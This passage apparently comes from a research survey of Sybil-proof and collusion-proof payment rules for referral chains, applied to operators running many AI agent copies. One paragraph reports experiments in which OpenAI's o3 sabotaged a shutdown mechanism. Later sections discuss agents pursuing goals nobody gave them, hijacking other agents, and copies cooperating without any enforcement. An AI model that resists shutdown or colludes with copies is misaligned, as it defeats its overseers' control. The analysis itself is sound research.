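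- The payer bases rewards only on position and chain length. The proof relies on this when it gives the middle position the same reward whether a false account or a real recruiter occupies it. Where the payer can measure each account's work, the conflict can disappear. For example, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, show that paying Bitcoin miners in proportion to their computing power is both Sybil-proof and collusion-proof if miners care only about their average earnings. A miner who splits into two accounts has no more computing power than before.

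- Every identity on the winning chain earns more than zero. Without this premise, the two-headed mechanisms are available.

- Extra identities are free. The Sybil-proofness condition compares rewards alone, and a cost for each extra identity would make it easier to satisfy.

- The payer cannot see which identities belong to the same owner. If it could, it could ignore the false ones and pay each owner once. In the open markets that Zhang and colleagues describe in *AgentValve*, agents register without approval from any central operator, and a standard for registering them, ERC-8004, lists Sybil manipulation as a security risk.

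- Any group of neighbours on the chain can pose as one participant and share the proceeds. This is doubtful for people. *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* argues that large groups are hard to form in a tree, because a participant would have to make deals with their recruiter's recruiter, their recruits' recruits and so on. *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms* (2024) adds that colluders generally want different outcomes, which is not a problem for a single owner with several identities.

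## Payment rules that give up part of one guarantee

A payer who wants everyone on the winning chain to earn something must let some duplicates or some mergers pay off. Several papers propose ways to limit the damage, and most of their rules have the same basic form. Each recruiter earns a fixed fraction r of what their recruit earns, and the solver's reward s(n) depends on the length of the chain:

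x(j,n) = r^(n−j) · s(n)

The balloon team's scheme fits this form, with r = 1/2 and a solver's reward that stays the same regardless of the chain's length. *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* shows that two later rules, one Sybil-proof and the other collusion-proof, also fit it. For a given r, the rules differ only in how fast the solver's reward falls as the chain gets longer.

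How fast the solver's reward falls with each extra identity determines whether participants gain by duplicating themselves or by merging. Adding one duplicate multiplies a participant's reward by (1+r) · s(n+1)/s(n), so it brings no gain if each extra identity divides the solver's reward by at least 1+r. Two participants gain by merging if that divisor exceeds 1+r, and three gain if it exceeds √(1+r+r²), which is smaller. With r = 1/2, the two thresholds are 1.5 and about 1.32, so a rule under which the reward falls fast enough to stop duplicates also rewards mergers of three.

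### The double geometric mechanism

The double geometric mechanism (DGM) falls exactly fast enough to stop duplicates. Its formula is

x(j,n) = (1−α)^(j−1) α^(n−j) δ

where α is between 0 and 1/2, and δ is both the reward of a lone solver and the most the payer ever spends. Keeping α below 1/2 ensures that a recruit earns more than their recruiter. With α = 1/3 and δ = 1, the rewards are:

| Chain length | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total |
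| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | | | | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | | | 1 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | | 7/9 |
| 4 | 1/27 | 2/27 | 4/27 | 8/27 | 5/9 |

A participant who adds one duplicate earns the same total reward as before, with a fraction α going to one identity and 1−α to the other. Adding a second duplicate reduces the total. For example, a lone solver with two duplicates earns 7/9 instead of 1.

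Participants can gain by colluding under this rule. In the same example, with α = 1/3, three participants who pose as one earn 1 instead of 7/9, or 29 percent more, and four earn 80 percent more. Merging a group of m multiplies its total payment by 3^(m−1)/(2^m − 1), which is about 19 for a group of ten. In a large group, each extra member multiplies this factor by about 1.5. Zhang and colleagues proved that no constant factor bounds the gain from collusion.

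The damage in money is smaller than this suggests, because the payer never spends more than δ. The factor for a group of ten is large because an honest chain of ten earns only about 5 percent of δ in total. Such low rewards are also a drawback, since the solver at the end of the chain gets less than 3 percent of δ, whereas the balloon team paid its finders 2,000 dollars regardless of the chain's length.

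It also gives recruits a reason to bypass their recruiters. Bob earns 2/3 if he solves the task after joining through Alice, but 1 if he solves it after reaching the payer without her. The models exclude this by assuming that people can join only by invitation.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the DGM is the only rule with its combination of properties, but this result needs an extra condition on the ratio between neighbours' rewards. If the ratio is fixed at r everywhere, stopping single duplicates requires dividing the solver's reward by at least 1+r at each step, and stopping mergers of two requires dividing it by at most 1+r, so only one rule is left. Without such a condition, other rules also have these properties. For example, the payer could add a flat bonus for the first identity on the chain, and neither duplicates nor mergers of two would bring any gain.

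### The fixed-total geometric mechanism

Nath and colleagues made the opposite choice and kept full protection against collusion. Their fixed-total geometric mechanism always spends the whole budget Π and divides it in geometric shares:

x(j,n) = r^(n−j) · (1−r)/(1−r^n) · Π

With r = 1/2 and Π = 1, a lone solver gets 1, a chain of two gets 1/3 and 2/3, and a chain of three gets 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

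Merging never helps a group. It shortens the chain, so the solver's position pays more. Everyone outside the group is at least as close to the solver as before, so they all earn more too. Since the total is fixed, the group must earn less, or the same if it includes the whole chain. On a chain of three, for instance, the last two participants earn 6/7 between them if they are honest and 2/3 if they merge.

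Adding duplicates does increase the solver's reward. Suppose Alice recruits Bob, who solves the task and is due 2/3. If he adds one duplicate, the payer sees a chain of three and Bob collects 2/7 + 4/7 = 6/7. Alice's reward falls from 1/3 to 1/7, and Bob gains exactly what she loses. With a second duplicate he gets 14/15, and with enough of them he gets almost the whole payment.

Alice can do the same to Bob. If only she uses a duplicate, her reward rises from 1/3 to 3/7. But if both use one duplicate each, Alice gets 1/5 and Bob gets 4/5, so she is worse off than if neither had cheated. The payer pays the same total in every case, but the more duplicates everyone uses, the less is left for recruiters, so they have less incentive to recruit.

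Nath and colleagues proved that duplicates can multiply a participant's reward by at most 1/(1−r), which is a doubling when r = 1/2. To limit the gain to at most 10 percent, a payer has to set r at 1/11 or less. A recruiter then gets at most an eleventh of what their recruit earns, so stronger protection against duplicates leaves less money to motivate recruiters.

They designed the rule for urgent tasks, where the payer would rather spend the whole budget than wait. It pays the solver the most of any rule that stays within budget, guarantees recruiters the fraction r and keeps to this limit on duplicates. They also found that, for a payer who wants to save money, the cheapest rule with similar guarantees pays the solver a constant amount. The balloon scheme is one such rule.

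Their answer to the remaining problem is that fake identities cost something in practice, so at some point another one is not worth creating. A new recruit can't work out where that point is, because they don't yet know whether they will be on the winning chain. They may therefore prefer to stay honest, since the most they can miss out on is limited. This argument is more persuasive when r is small, because with r = 1/2 an honest recruit could be giving up as much as they earn.

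### A rule in between

The generalized contribution reward mechanism, also from *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks*, gives up both guarantees in part:

x(i,n) = α^(n−i)/(1+α)^i · Π

Here i is the position and α is between 0 and 1. The paper presents it as a separate family, but it has the same basic form as the other two, with r = α(1+α). Each extra identity divides the solver's reward by 1+α. This factor is less than the 1+r needed to stop duplicates, so adding a single duplicate is always profitable.

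With α = 1/2, r is 3/4. Adding one duplicate multiplies a participant's reward by 1.17, adding two by 1.03 and adding three by 0.81, so a participant gains most by adding one. Since merging is the reverse of splitting, groups of two or three lose by merging and only groups of four or more gain. The next table shows the factor by which cheating multiplies the reward under each of the three rules, all with r = 3/4. A factor above 1 is a gain.

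| Who cheats | DGM | Fixed total | Generalized contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solver on a chain of 2, with 1 duplicate | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| The same solver, with 2 duplicates | 0.76 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| The same solver, with 3 duplicates | 0.51 | 1.57 | 0.81 |
| Whole chain of 2, posing as one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Whole chain of 3, posing as one | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Whole chain of 4, posing as one | 1.96 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
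| Whole chain of 10, posing as one | 40.8 | 1.00 | 10.2 |

The term "λ-Sybil-proof" makes the rule sound safer than it is, because the paper defines it to mean that adding exactly λ duplicates, rather than up to λ, brings no gain. At α = 1/2, the rule is 3-Sybil-proof, but a participant can still gain by adding one duplicate.

A larger α deters larger groups from merging but makes duplicates more profitable. At α = 0.9, groups of up to nine lose by merging, but someone with two duplicates earns 56 percent more. Recruiters also earn more than their recruits then, which is odd if the payer mainly wants the task solved. If recruits must earn at least as much as their recruiters, α can be at most about 0.62, and groups of four always gain by merging. If α is below about 0.47, groups of three gain as well. Duplicates never more than double the reward, whatever α is.

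The paper's simulations also use the same r for all three rules. Under the fixed-total rule, every additional duplicate raised the reward, while under the new rule the gain peaked and then fell. Merged groups gained less under the new rule than under the DGM at every value of r tested. The formulas imply that this is always true, because the solver's reward falls more slowly under the new rule.

The paper also concludes that duplicates earn less under the new rule than under the fixed-total one, except when there is a lone solver. The fixed-total rule already pays a lone solver the whole budget, so they gain nothing from duplicates. At α = 1/2, the new rule pays them only two thirds of the budget, and adding a duplicate raises that payment by 17 percent.

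### Sybil-proof on average

The direct referral rule in *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* removes the gain from duplicates only on average. It mainly rewards the solver and the solver's direct recruiter, and pays everyone else on the chain a minimum of 1. A recruiter can have many duplicates, but at most one of them can be the solver's direct recruiter.

Suppose the payer is willing to search a chain of at most three people, each of whom has an even chance of knowing the answer. The paper's formulas, together with the minimum payment, give these rewards:

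| Chain length | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.5 | | |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alice doesn't know the answer and passes the question to Bob, who can pass it to Carol. If Alice is honest, she earns 1.5 if Bob knows the answer (probability 1/2) and 1 if only Carol knows it (probability 1/4), so she earns 1 on average. If she adds a duplicate, Bob moves to the third position and she earns 2 if he knows the answer. But Carol is now out of range, so Alice earns nothing if Bob doesn't know, and her average is still 1.

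If Alice finds out beforehand that Bob knows the answer, the duplicate earns her 2 instead of 1.5. The paper states that the rule is not Sybil-proof if participants know the outcome. Even the guarantee on average holds only as a Nash equilibrium, so it depends on everyone else being honest.

When people can invite more than one person, the payer picks the closest solver. A duplicate then moves Alice's whole branch further from the payer and lowers its chance of winning. To set the rewards, the payer needs to know how rare the answer is and how many people each participant is likely to invite, which is hard to know in a network of strangers.

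Collusion remains profitable. If only Carol knows the answer, the three of them earn 3 by reporting honestly and 3.5 by having Alice report it as her own.

### An auction that lists both properties

A diffusion auction is a sale in which buyers can invite other buyers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions*, compare nine designs and list only their own as both Sybil-proof and collusion-proof. According to a footnote, the collusion-proofness claim applies to a modified version that may bring the seller less revenue.

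In the simplest case, the buyers form a line, each invited by the one before, and each values the item at between 0 and 1. A later buyer wins with a probability equal to how much their bid exceeds the highest earlier bid. The first buyer wins with the remaining probability. A later buyer who wins pays the average of their own bid and the highest earlier bid, and this money goes to the first buyer as a referral reward.

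In the paper's example, four buyers bid 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and win with probabilities of 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. If the fourth buyer wins, they pay 0.7 to the first. A duplicate doesn't help the third buyer, whose expected gain is 0.02 whether they bid 0.4 honestly or bid 0.3 under one identity and 0.4 under another.

For other networks, the auction first arranges the buyers in a line, with those closest to the seller in front. The first buyer pays the seller an extra amount, which depends on the highest bid among the buyers who could have taken part without the first buyer.

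The paper's definition of "collusion-proof" covers more kinds of collusion than the one used for path mechanisms. Besides posing as fewer buyers, a group may bid falsely, withhold invitations or stay out of the auction. But the definition applies to fewer groups, because all members must value the item equally and be connected to each other in the network. The paper guarantees only that such a group can't raise its total expected gain.

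To get this guarantee, the modified version leaves anyone who could collude with the first buyer out of the extra payment. This can greatly reduce the seller's revenue. In another of the paper's examples, the seller knows two buyers who value the item at 0.1. They know each other, and both know a third buyer who values it at 1. The seller earns 0.5 under the original version but nothing under the modified one, because all three buyers could collude.

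None of this contradicts the impossibility theorem, because the rewards depend on bids as well as positions, and only the first buyer receives a referral reward. Buyers between the first buyer and the winner get nothing, much as under a two-headed mechanism. Inviting others doesn't hurt these buyers, since later bids don't affect their chance of winning.

### The case for tolerating large coalitions

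Zhang and colleagues defend the DGM by arguing that participants who are far apart in a social network rarely collude. *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* likewise describes groups of more than three as hard to assemble, and says the groups that profit under its own rule may be too large to form.

This is an assumption about how people behave, and it is weakest for the DGM, where three participants are enough to collude profitably. With α = 1/3 and δ = 9,000 dollars, an honest chain of three pays Alice 1,000 dollars, Bob 2,000 and Carol, who has the answer, 4,000. Suppose Alice promises Bob 1,000 dollars if he reports the answer as his own, and Bob buys it from Carol for 4,500. The payer sees a chain of two and pays Alice 3,000 dollars and Bob 6,000. After the side payments, Alice has 2,000, Bob 2,500 and Carol 4,500, so all three are better off.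 Alice and Carol don't have to meet, because Bob knows them both.

Longer chains need more of these deals, and any of them can fail, so the defence is more plausible for the larger groups that profit under the generalized contribution rule. But the defence assumes that every link joins two separate people who have to bargain, which may not be true of copies run by one operator.

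## Who counts as one participant when an operator runs many copies

An operator that runs three copies on a chain doesn't have to bargain with anyone, because the money goes to the same owner whether it reports the answer through one account or three. The conditions for Sybil-proofness and collusion-proofness both compare sums of rewards, so for the theorem a participant is whoever collects the combined rewards. In the balloon contest that was one person, but with copies it depends on who owns them and what the payer can see.

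The papers on path mechanisms do not cover these ownership questions, so this section applies their definitions to four cases.

### One operator owns the whole chain

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are copies run by one operator. Under the double geometric mechanism with α = 1/3 and δ = 9,000 dollars, they together earn 7,000 dollars as three identities and 9,000 as one. Three separate people would need side payments to collect the extra 2,000 dollars, but the operator can collect it just by using a single account.

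When there is only one owner, no one haggles over the surplus, which was one of the objections Nath and colleagues raised to such mergers. No participant loses money either, because there is only one to pay. Collusion-proofness therefore protects no one in this case.

The payer can still overpay, but can prevent this by choosing a suitable rule. The operator will report whichever number of copies brings the largest total payment. Under the double geometric mechanism, the operator will report one or two copies. Under the balloon scheme, it will report as many as possible, because the total rises from $2,000 towards $4,000 as copies are added. Under a rule that always pays the same total, such as the fixed-total geometric mechanism, the operator gains nothing by changing the number of copies, and the payer knows the bill in advance.

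The remaining objection is that the payer may want to know the true number of copies, either to plan the next task or to treat each copy's report as a separate opinion. The second use is risky even when the number is true. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* describes an experiment in which a language model wrote reports on synthetic documents, and a simple method combined the reports as if they were independent. The method's stated range contained the true value 94 percent of the time with one report, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 reports on the same underlying evidence, because the range became far too narrow.

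A path mechanism can't give a sole owner a positive reason to report the true number of copies. The total payment depends only on the reported number, so an operator with 3 copies and an operator with 30 choose from the same totals and prefer the same one. The payer can at most make all the totals equal, which removes the reason to lie.

A constant total is enough for this if one operator really does own the whole chain. It is not enough if the operator might own only part of it. Consider a rule that divides 1,000 dollars by paying each recruiter an amount fixed by position and giving the solver the rest:

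| Chain length | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | | | |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | | |
| 3 | 500 | 250 | 250 | |
| 4 | 500 | 250 | 125 | 125 |

Suppose Alice is an outsider who recruited the operator, and the operator's copies fill the rest of the chain. The operator then earns 500 dollars whether it reports one copy, two or three. So this rule pays everyone, and any operator at the solver's end of the chain gains nothing by reporting more or fewer copies. The rule fails when an operator recruits an outside solver, because that operator earns 500 dollars with one identity at position 1 and 750 dollars with two. To remove this gain, the payer would have to cut the second position's payment from 250 dollars to zero.

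The same thing happens under every path mechanism. If the rule must be neutral about how many copies an operator reports, wherever the operator sits on the chain, the inequalities for Sybil-proofness and collusion-proofness both become equations. A rule that satisfies the equations also satisfies the inequalities, so the impossibility proof applies. Every position between the first and the last then earns nothing, which leaves only the two-headed mechanisms of Zhang and colleagues.

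### Several operators whom the payer cannot tell apart

In an open market, three identities on a chain could belong to one, two or three operators. If each operator's identities are next to each other, there are four possible ownership patterns: AAA, AAB, ABB and ABC. For ten identities there are 512. The payer sees the same chain in every pattern, so it has to pay it the same way.

If the payer wants every operator on the winning chain to earn something, it has to pay every position, because any position could be the only one an operator holds. In the pattern ABC, for example, operator B owns only the middle identity, so the middle position has to earn more than zero.

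An honest operator here uses one identity, however many copies it runs. Both inequalities then apply with operators in place of people, so the theorem holds unchanged, whether or not the operators' agents have the same weights.

Copies weaken one practical defence against collusion, which is that large groups are hard to assemble. The difficulty depends on how many separate operators have to agree, not how many copies they run. If three firms run ten copies each, two deals are enough to bring all thirty copies into one group.

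The payer's ignorance is a realistic assumption. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents on blockchains, lists Sybil-resistant identity for agents as an open problem and notes that no current standard guarantees that agents can be counted as distinct. Methods that tie an account to one human body or one set of social relationships don't work for software that anyone can duplicate at almost no cost. The paper suggests defining an agent's uniqueness by model fingerprints, statements from operators or collateral. Model fingerprints would be the wrong basis for dividing rewards, because they would count two rival firms that use the same model as one participant and one firm that uses two models as two.

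A payer can limit its losses without knowing who the operators are. *AgentValve* (Zhang et al.) caps the total that a cluster of suspect identities can draw, based on the capacity of the links into the cluster from outside, so adding identities inside it does not raise the cap. The payer still has to divide the reward among positions, and the theorem applies to that division.

### The payer knows who owns each identity

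If the payer knows who owns each identity, it can count adjacent identities with the same owner as one participant and then apply the fixed-total geometric mechanism to the shortened chain.

Suppose the budget is 9,300 dollars, each recruiter gets half of what their recruit gets, and the chain is A, A, A, B, B. If each identity were paid separately, A would earn 2,100 dollars and B 7,200. Collapsing each operator's neighbouring identities into one leaves the chain A, B, and the operators earn 3,100 and 6,200 dollars. Neither operator can change these payments by adding neighbouring identities, and the fixed-total rule already resists mergers. Both guarantees hold, and every operator earns something.

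This does not contradict the theorem, because rewards now depend on ownership as well as position and length. Once an operator gains nothing from neighbouring duplicates, the payer could also use the balloon scheme, which resists mergers and always pays the solver 2,000 dollars.

The closest published precedent, Burnat and Davidson's *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026), concerns payments for training data. It starts from the Shapley value, which pays each provider its average contribution over all the orders in which the providers could join. If two providers' datasets are worth 1 together and nothing apart, each provider gets 1/2. If one of them splits its data between two accounts, and the data from all three accounts is needed to produce any value, each account gets 1/3 and the provider that split its data collects 2/3. Burnat and Davidson prove that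 no rule can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also prevent providers from gaining this way.

Their remedy is to group the data that appear to belong together and pay the groups. On synthetic classification tasks with duplicated or nearly duplicated data, this cut the return from cheating from 1.74 to 0.96 times the honest payment. The grouping relied on similarity between data items, so it can't detect a provider who splits a dataset into dissimilar parts. Similarly, comparing the work of copies that do different subtasks would not show that they have one owner, so the payer needs evidence about the accounts themselves.

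Duplicates become profitable again if the payer mistakes one operator for two, and the payer underpays two operators if it mistakes them for one. For example, on a chain A, B, C with a budget of 2,100 dollars, B and C should earn 1,800 dollars between them, but would share only 1,400 if the payer treated them as one operator.

### When one owner appears twice

Collapsing neighbours with the same owner into one participant does not change a chain owned by A, B and A, in that order. Such a chain could arise innocently if one of A's agents passes a task to contractor B's agent, which passes it to another of A's agents. With the same 2,100-dollar budget, the three positions earn 300, 600 and 1,200 dollars, so A gets 1,500 dollars and B gets 600.

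A would earn more by bypassing B. A's second copy can send the answer straight to its first, which then reports it as a lone solver and collects the full 2,100 dollars. The fixed-total rule doesn't prevent this because it protects only against mergers among groups of neighbours, and B is between A's two copies.

On longer chains, A can also gain by deliberately appearing twice. Suppose the budget is $21,700 and A knows an operator, D, who will recruit the solver, C. If A invites D directly, the chain is A, D, C and A earns $3,100. If A instead has a second identity join through B and uses it to invite D, the chain is A, B, A, D, C. A's two positions then earn $700 and $2,800, a total of $3,500, which is $400 more than A earns by inviting D directly. Most of what D and C lose goes to B, even though A could have reached D without B.

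The payer therefore needs an extra rule that counts each owner once and cuts out everything between an owner's first and last appearance in the chain. A, B, A becomes A, and A, B, A, D, C becomes A, D, C. If the repeats overlap, the payer can merge each owner's identities and use the shortest chain of owners that leads to the solver. *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* already has the payer choose the solver with the shortest chain, and this rule applies the same idea to owners. An operator then gains nothing from a second identity if its first could have sent the same invitations.

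The drawback is that B earns nothing in the chain A, B, A, which is harsh if A's two copies could not have found each other without B. But the payer can't protect B by paying for the middle position, because A can always leave B out of the report and keep the 600 dollars.

Separate operators could also abuse the extra rule. On an honest chain A, B, C, operators A and C could register under one owner to cut B out, which would raise their joint earnings from $1,500 to $2,100. But they could also cut B out without the rule, by having C send A the answer. Collusion-proofness as the papers define it doesn't cover groups that skip someone in the chain, so when the payer knows the owners, the conflict in the theorem disappears but some kinds of collusion remain.

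### The operator pays its own copies

An operator can also give out the rewards, for example when it trains a team of agents and scores each one. Of the 84 works in Zhang's survey of training methods for agent teams, 23 assign a training signal to individual agents. If each copy acts to raise its own score, each copy counts as one participant.

The theorem does not automatically apply to an operator's copies, because it assumes that whoever creates a duplicate collects the duplicate's reward and that a merged group can share its proceeds. Suppose an operator divides 12 points equally among the copies on a chain. On a chain of three, each gets 4. If one copy adds a duplicate, each of the four gets 3. The copy that added the duplicate now has 6 points together with it, but its own score has fallen from 4 to 3. Whether this is a gain depends on whether that copy also values the duplicate's points.

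The same applies to merging. If three copies pose as one, one copy gets 12 points and the other two get none. People could divide the proceeds afterwards, but a copy can't transfer part of a training score, so the other two have no reason to agree. Equal division gives everyone points and resists both kinds of cheating, as long as each copy values only its own score. If the copies value one another's scores, their combined score matters again. If they value all scores equally, they have the same incentives as a sole owner, and equal division leaves them indifferent.

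Such an operator also knows much more than a payer in an open market. *SwarmBench* describes systems in which the lead agent creates subagents at run time (*SwarmBench*, 2026). Nobody knows beforehand how many there will be, but the operator's software starts each one and can log it. The traces that Zhang's survey proposes would record when an agent starts a subagent, delegates work, sends a message, uses a tool or returns a result. If the log is complete, a copy can't pass off a duplicate as an independent recruit.

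The log doesn't show whether a new copy was worth starting. Counting all copies started by the same agent as one participant doesn't help, since the lead agent started all of them, including the useful ones. Kimi's developers faced this problem in training, even though they could see every subagent. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that they rewarded running subagents in parallel, because the lead agent otherwise tended to do everything itself, and rewarded finished subtasks to discourage useless subagents. They gradually reduced both rewards to zero, so that by the end they rewarded only the quality of the result.

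They also measured running time by the slowest branch, so an extra copy improves this measure only if it shortens that branch. If the lead agent takes one step and starts three subagents that need 10, 12 and 20 steps, the stage counts as 21 steps. Adding an idle subagent leaves the count at 21, while splitting the 20-step job into two 10-step jobs for separate subagents reduces it to 13.

The subagents in that system did not respond to rewards, because the developers kept the subagents' weights fixed and trained only the lead agent. They did this partly because a good or bad final answer doesn't show which subagent deserves the credit. The team therefore had one participant for the purposes of the theorem.

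When every agent in a tree does respond to its own reward, the operator can let each one pay the agents directly below it. Suppose a subagent gets a reward of 0.8 for a quick summary and 0.5 for a careful check. The agent above it can offer 0.3 for the check, just enough to make up the difference, and will do so if the check is worth more than that to it. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2025) prove in *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* that such payments can lead the whole tree towards the actions with the highest total reward. Their model has a fixed tree, lets each agent see what the agents below it do, and assumes that agents don't try to manipulate one another. Agents in the model can't add copies of themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the payments would still work if they could.

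### Does "one agent" mean anything for software?

A possible objection to all four cases is that software doesn't come in natural units. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and also consults models from other companies. One of these systems then uses a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each has its own task and memory. An agent may also get new weights, instructions and conversation history over time, with no clear point at which it becomes a different agent.

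Arbel and colleagues distinguish two ways of identifying an AI. Thin identification connects each action to a responsible human. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. When the money goes to operators, thin identification is enough to apply the theorem, because the payer only needs to know which earnings go to the same operator. The operator's income is the same whether its 18 copies are one mind or 18.

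This answer assumes that the copies act for their operator. Arbel and colleagues doubt that they always will, since agents can pursue goals that nobody gave them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions that an agent can also compromise other operators' agents and make them act on its behalf. One party would then own an identity while another decided what it reported. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, with human owners and AI managers, that would hold money and be liable for what its agents do. It would give a payer a definite unit to pay, but it exists only as a proposal.

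The objection has more force when copies respond to their own rewards. Arbel and colleagues give the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty. If both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty goes free, and the law has to treat them as one. Likewise, for payments, copies count as separate participants if each values only its own rewards, and as one participant with several identities if they value one another's. Two systems with the same weights and the same tree could therefore require different payment rules if their copies have different goals.

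There is little evidence about which description fits current models. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that had resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer from this that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. They may be right, but the added warning also made the shutdown sound more serious, and the experiments didn't test whether a model would give up a reward so that a copy could have it.

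*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the view that a model's persona, such as its "helpful assistant" character, is a single mind present on every server that runs it. The main objection is that running instances have no psychological connection to one another and can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. The paper's reply is that a mind could have many branches, much as one person believes different things at different ages. Even if the single-mind view is correct, it doesn't settle who counts as one participant in a payment scheme. Two instances of one persona could compete for a reward, and two unrelated models could work for the same operator and pool all their earnings.

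## What shared weights change about collusion

Two rival firms can rent the same model. Their agents then have identical weights, but neither firm gets any of the other's money. Agents can share four different things:

- Weights determine how an agent responds to a given input.
- Instructions tell it what to aim for and whom it works for.
- Information is whatever it has in its context window, such as its operator's costs or an answer it has just found.
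- Earnings are the rewards that its operator collects.

These don't have to go together, as four common arrangements show:

| | Weights | Instructions | Information | Earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm's team of copies | Same | From one firm | Shared if the firm wants | Shared |
| One firm's team on two models | Different | From one firm | Shared if the firm wants | Shared |
| Rival firms renting one model | Same | Separate | Separate | Separate |
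| Rival firms using one ready-made agent | Same | Mostly the same | Separate | Separate |

Several identities become one economic party only by sharing earnings. If Alice, Bob and Carol belong to three different firms and all pose as Alice, Alice's firm gets the whole reward, and the other two get nothing unless it pays them. Identical weights don't transfer the reward between firms, but they can make it easier for the firms' agents to arrive at the same plan.

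### What holds human colluders back

*Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997), by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, analyzes the obstacles to collusion between two suppliers who work for one buyer. Each supplier alone knows its own costs. A third party, who doesn't know these costs, offers the suppliers a side agreement about what to tell the buyer and how to divide the proceeds. The agreement must give both suppliers reason to join and to reveal their true costs, which is difficult because a supplier can get a larger share by misstating them. Private information therefore makes collusion harder, and the buyer can take advantage of this when designing the contract.

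A simpler bargain shows how private information can prevent a profitable merger. In the earlier example of the double geometric mechanism, Alice, Bob and Carol earn 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dollars if they are honest and 9,000 in total if they merge. Suppose cheating would also cost Carol's firm future work, worth either nothing or 1,500 dollars with equal probability, and only her firm knows which. The merger brings in an extra 2,000 dollars, so it is profitable in both cases.

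Alice and Bob make Carol a single offer. If they offer just over 5,500 dollars, she always accepts, and they keep almost 3,500 between them. If they offer just over 4,000, she accepts only when she has nothing to lose. With this lower offer, they keep almost 5,000 dollars half the time and earn their honest 3,000 otherwise, which averages almost 4,000. They therefore prefer the lower offer, and the merger doesn't happen half the time.

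Laffont and Martimort assumed that nobody could break the side agreement, but a court is unlikely to enforce a deal to cheat the payer. Carol has to give up her answer before Alice collects the reward, so without enforcement Alice can keep all of it.

If Alice's and Carol's agents have the same weights, both obstacles remain. Alice's firm can run its own copy of the model to see how it responds to various offers, but this won't reveal what Carol's firm stands to lose. Only shared information would reveal that, and Carol's firm has a reason to keep it private. Identical weights also don't force Alice to pay. A blockchain program could hold the reward and divide it automatically, but that would work just as well for agents with different weights. Shared weights would matter here only if they could replace enforcement, and there is a serious argument that they can.

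### Cooperation between agents that reason alike

The argument concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of it in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets none. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so under standard game theory a player should defect.

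Now suppose the other player is an exact copy with the same input. Both will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 2 points each and 1 point each. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's will therefore cooperate, without any message or promise. Evidential decision theory recommends this. Causal decision theory recommends defecting even here, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right.

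The evidential argument extends to imperfect copies. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 1/2. If each player gets 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, mutual cooperation earns each of them 5. The threshold then falls to 1/5, so the players can be less similar when they have more to gain from cooperating.

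Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, reach a related result without choosing between the decision theories. They analyze the people who send programs to play on their behalf. Before moving, each program receives a noisy measurement of how different the two programs are, and it cooperates if that number is no higher than a threshold its owner has chosen. In one example, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

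If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate and each owner gets 3 points. If one owner lowers the threshold to 0.9, that owner's program defects 20 percent of the time, which gains the owner 0.2 points. But the gap between the thresholds makes the other program defect 10 percent of the time, which lowers that same owner's score by 0.3 points. The owner ends up with 2.9, and lowering the threshold further increases the loss. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and can't sign a contract.

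Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. When two networks with random starting weights took turns learning to do their best against each other, they generally ended up defecting. When each network first practised against copies of itself and against random opponents, the two settled on partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. Their average score was about −2.8, where full cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection earns −5.

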